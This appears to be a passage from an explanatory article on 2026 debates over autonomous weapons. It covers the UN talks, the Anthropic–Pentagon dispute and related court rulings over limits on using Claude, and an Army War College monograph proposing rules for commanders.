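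The conference ended before dawn on November 21 with a weaker agreement. Members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they did not promise to make it binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

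The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. The agreement keeps the largest military powers in the talks and sets a date for a result, but it imposes no new legal duty on soldiers who launch autonomous weapons.

Some observers want supporters of a treaty to negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need Russia's consent, but it also would not bind Russia, so countries that expect to fight Russia might refuse to join. A treaty can still discourage countries that haven't joined from using a weapon by making it less acceptable, though this works poorly when an army thinks it needs the weapon to avoid defeat.

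### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American supplier that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who sets limits on these weapons. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work.

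Anthropic accepted some autonomy in weapons. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He said fully autonomous weapons might also prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also said the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon research reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

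Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. A supplier that could change or withdraw its model might also leave soldiers without software they depended on mid-battle.

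If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, Anthropic's condition would have restricted it little at first. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic's reliability argument is also stronger for some uses than others. A drone diving at a truck usually relies on a small image-recognition program. A large model like Claude is more likely to help choose targets or coordinate many weapons from a command post, where it could determine whom the drones attack without flying them.

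The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court settled whether an AI model is reliable enough to choose targets.

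### When and where to use autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 explains in detail how to get an autonomous weapon approved, but gives commanders little guidance on using it. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should fill this gap with policy that defines good human judgment throughout an attack, not just in the last moments. Deveraux thinks asking whether a person is in, on or out of the loop causes confusion, because people design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it.

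The monograph proposes rules in four areas:

- **Certification.** The army would train and certify the people who plan attacks with these weapons, and give one organisation overall responsibility for them.
- **Authority.** A commander with trained staff could authorise a launch after the same kind of planning that other destructive weapons require. The power to do so should not sit at an unnecessarily high level.
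- **Restrictions.** General rules could limit the types of target and situation, and a checklist would make each unit set further limits for its own mission.
- **Accountability.** Units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, and a shared database would spread the lessons, as the military already does for aircraft accidents.

Deveraux applies these rules to hunting important targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying ground to an enemy. Weapons that act without direct supervision have long been used for all three, such as mines for denying ground. The monograph treats missile defence separately, as a case of people and machines working together, because armies already accept that it needs a very fast response.

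The Pentagon would learn more from failures under this system than it does from a one-time review. The accountability rules would also require changes to the weapons. A drone without a link would have to store its data somewhere that would survive the attack, or another drone would have to record the attack.

Supporters of a ban can best reply that Deveraux's idea of control is too broad to rule anything out. If people are "always in control" because they designed and launched a weapon, then they control a landmine that kills a child ten years later. The laws of war require commanders to judge whether the target of a particular attack is military, how many civilians might die, and whether to call the attack off when the facts change. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Commanders who complete a checklist before launch cannot use it to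 account for a bus that arrives afterwards, and investigating the attack later does not protect the passengers.

The precedent of mines, which Deveraux uses, also supports the other side. Most countries banned anti-personnel mines by treaty because the mines exploded under soldiers and farmers alike and kept killing long after the fighting had moved on. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since decided to leave the treaty because they want every means of stopping an invasion.

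The reply is strongest against weapons that search for a long time in places where civilians may appear. It is much weaker against a drone that spends two minutes searching for tanks in a field scouts have just checked, because little can change in that time. Deveraux and the ICRC could probably agree on limits of time and place for such a weapon, but they would still disagree about whether it could attack the tank's crew after they climbed out.
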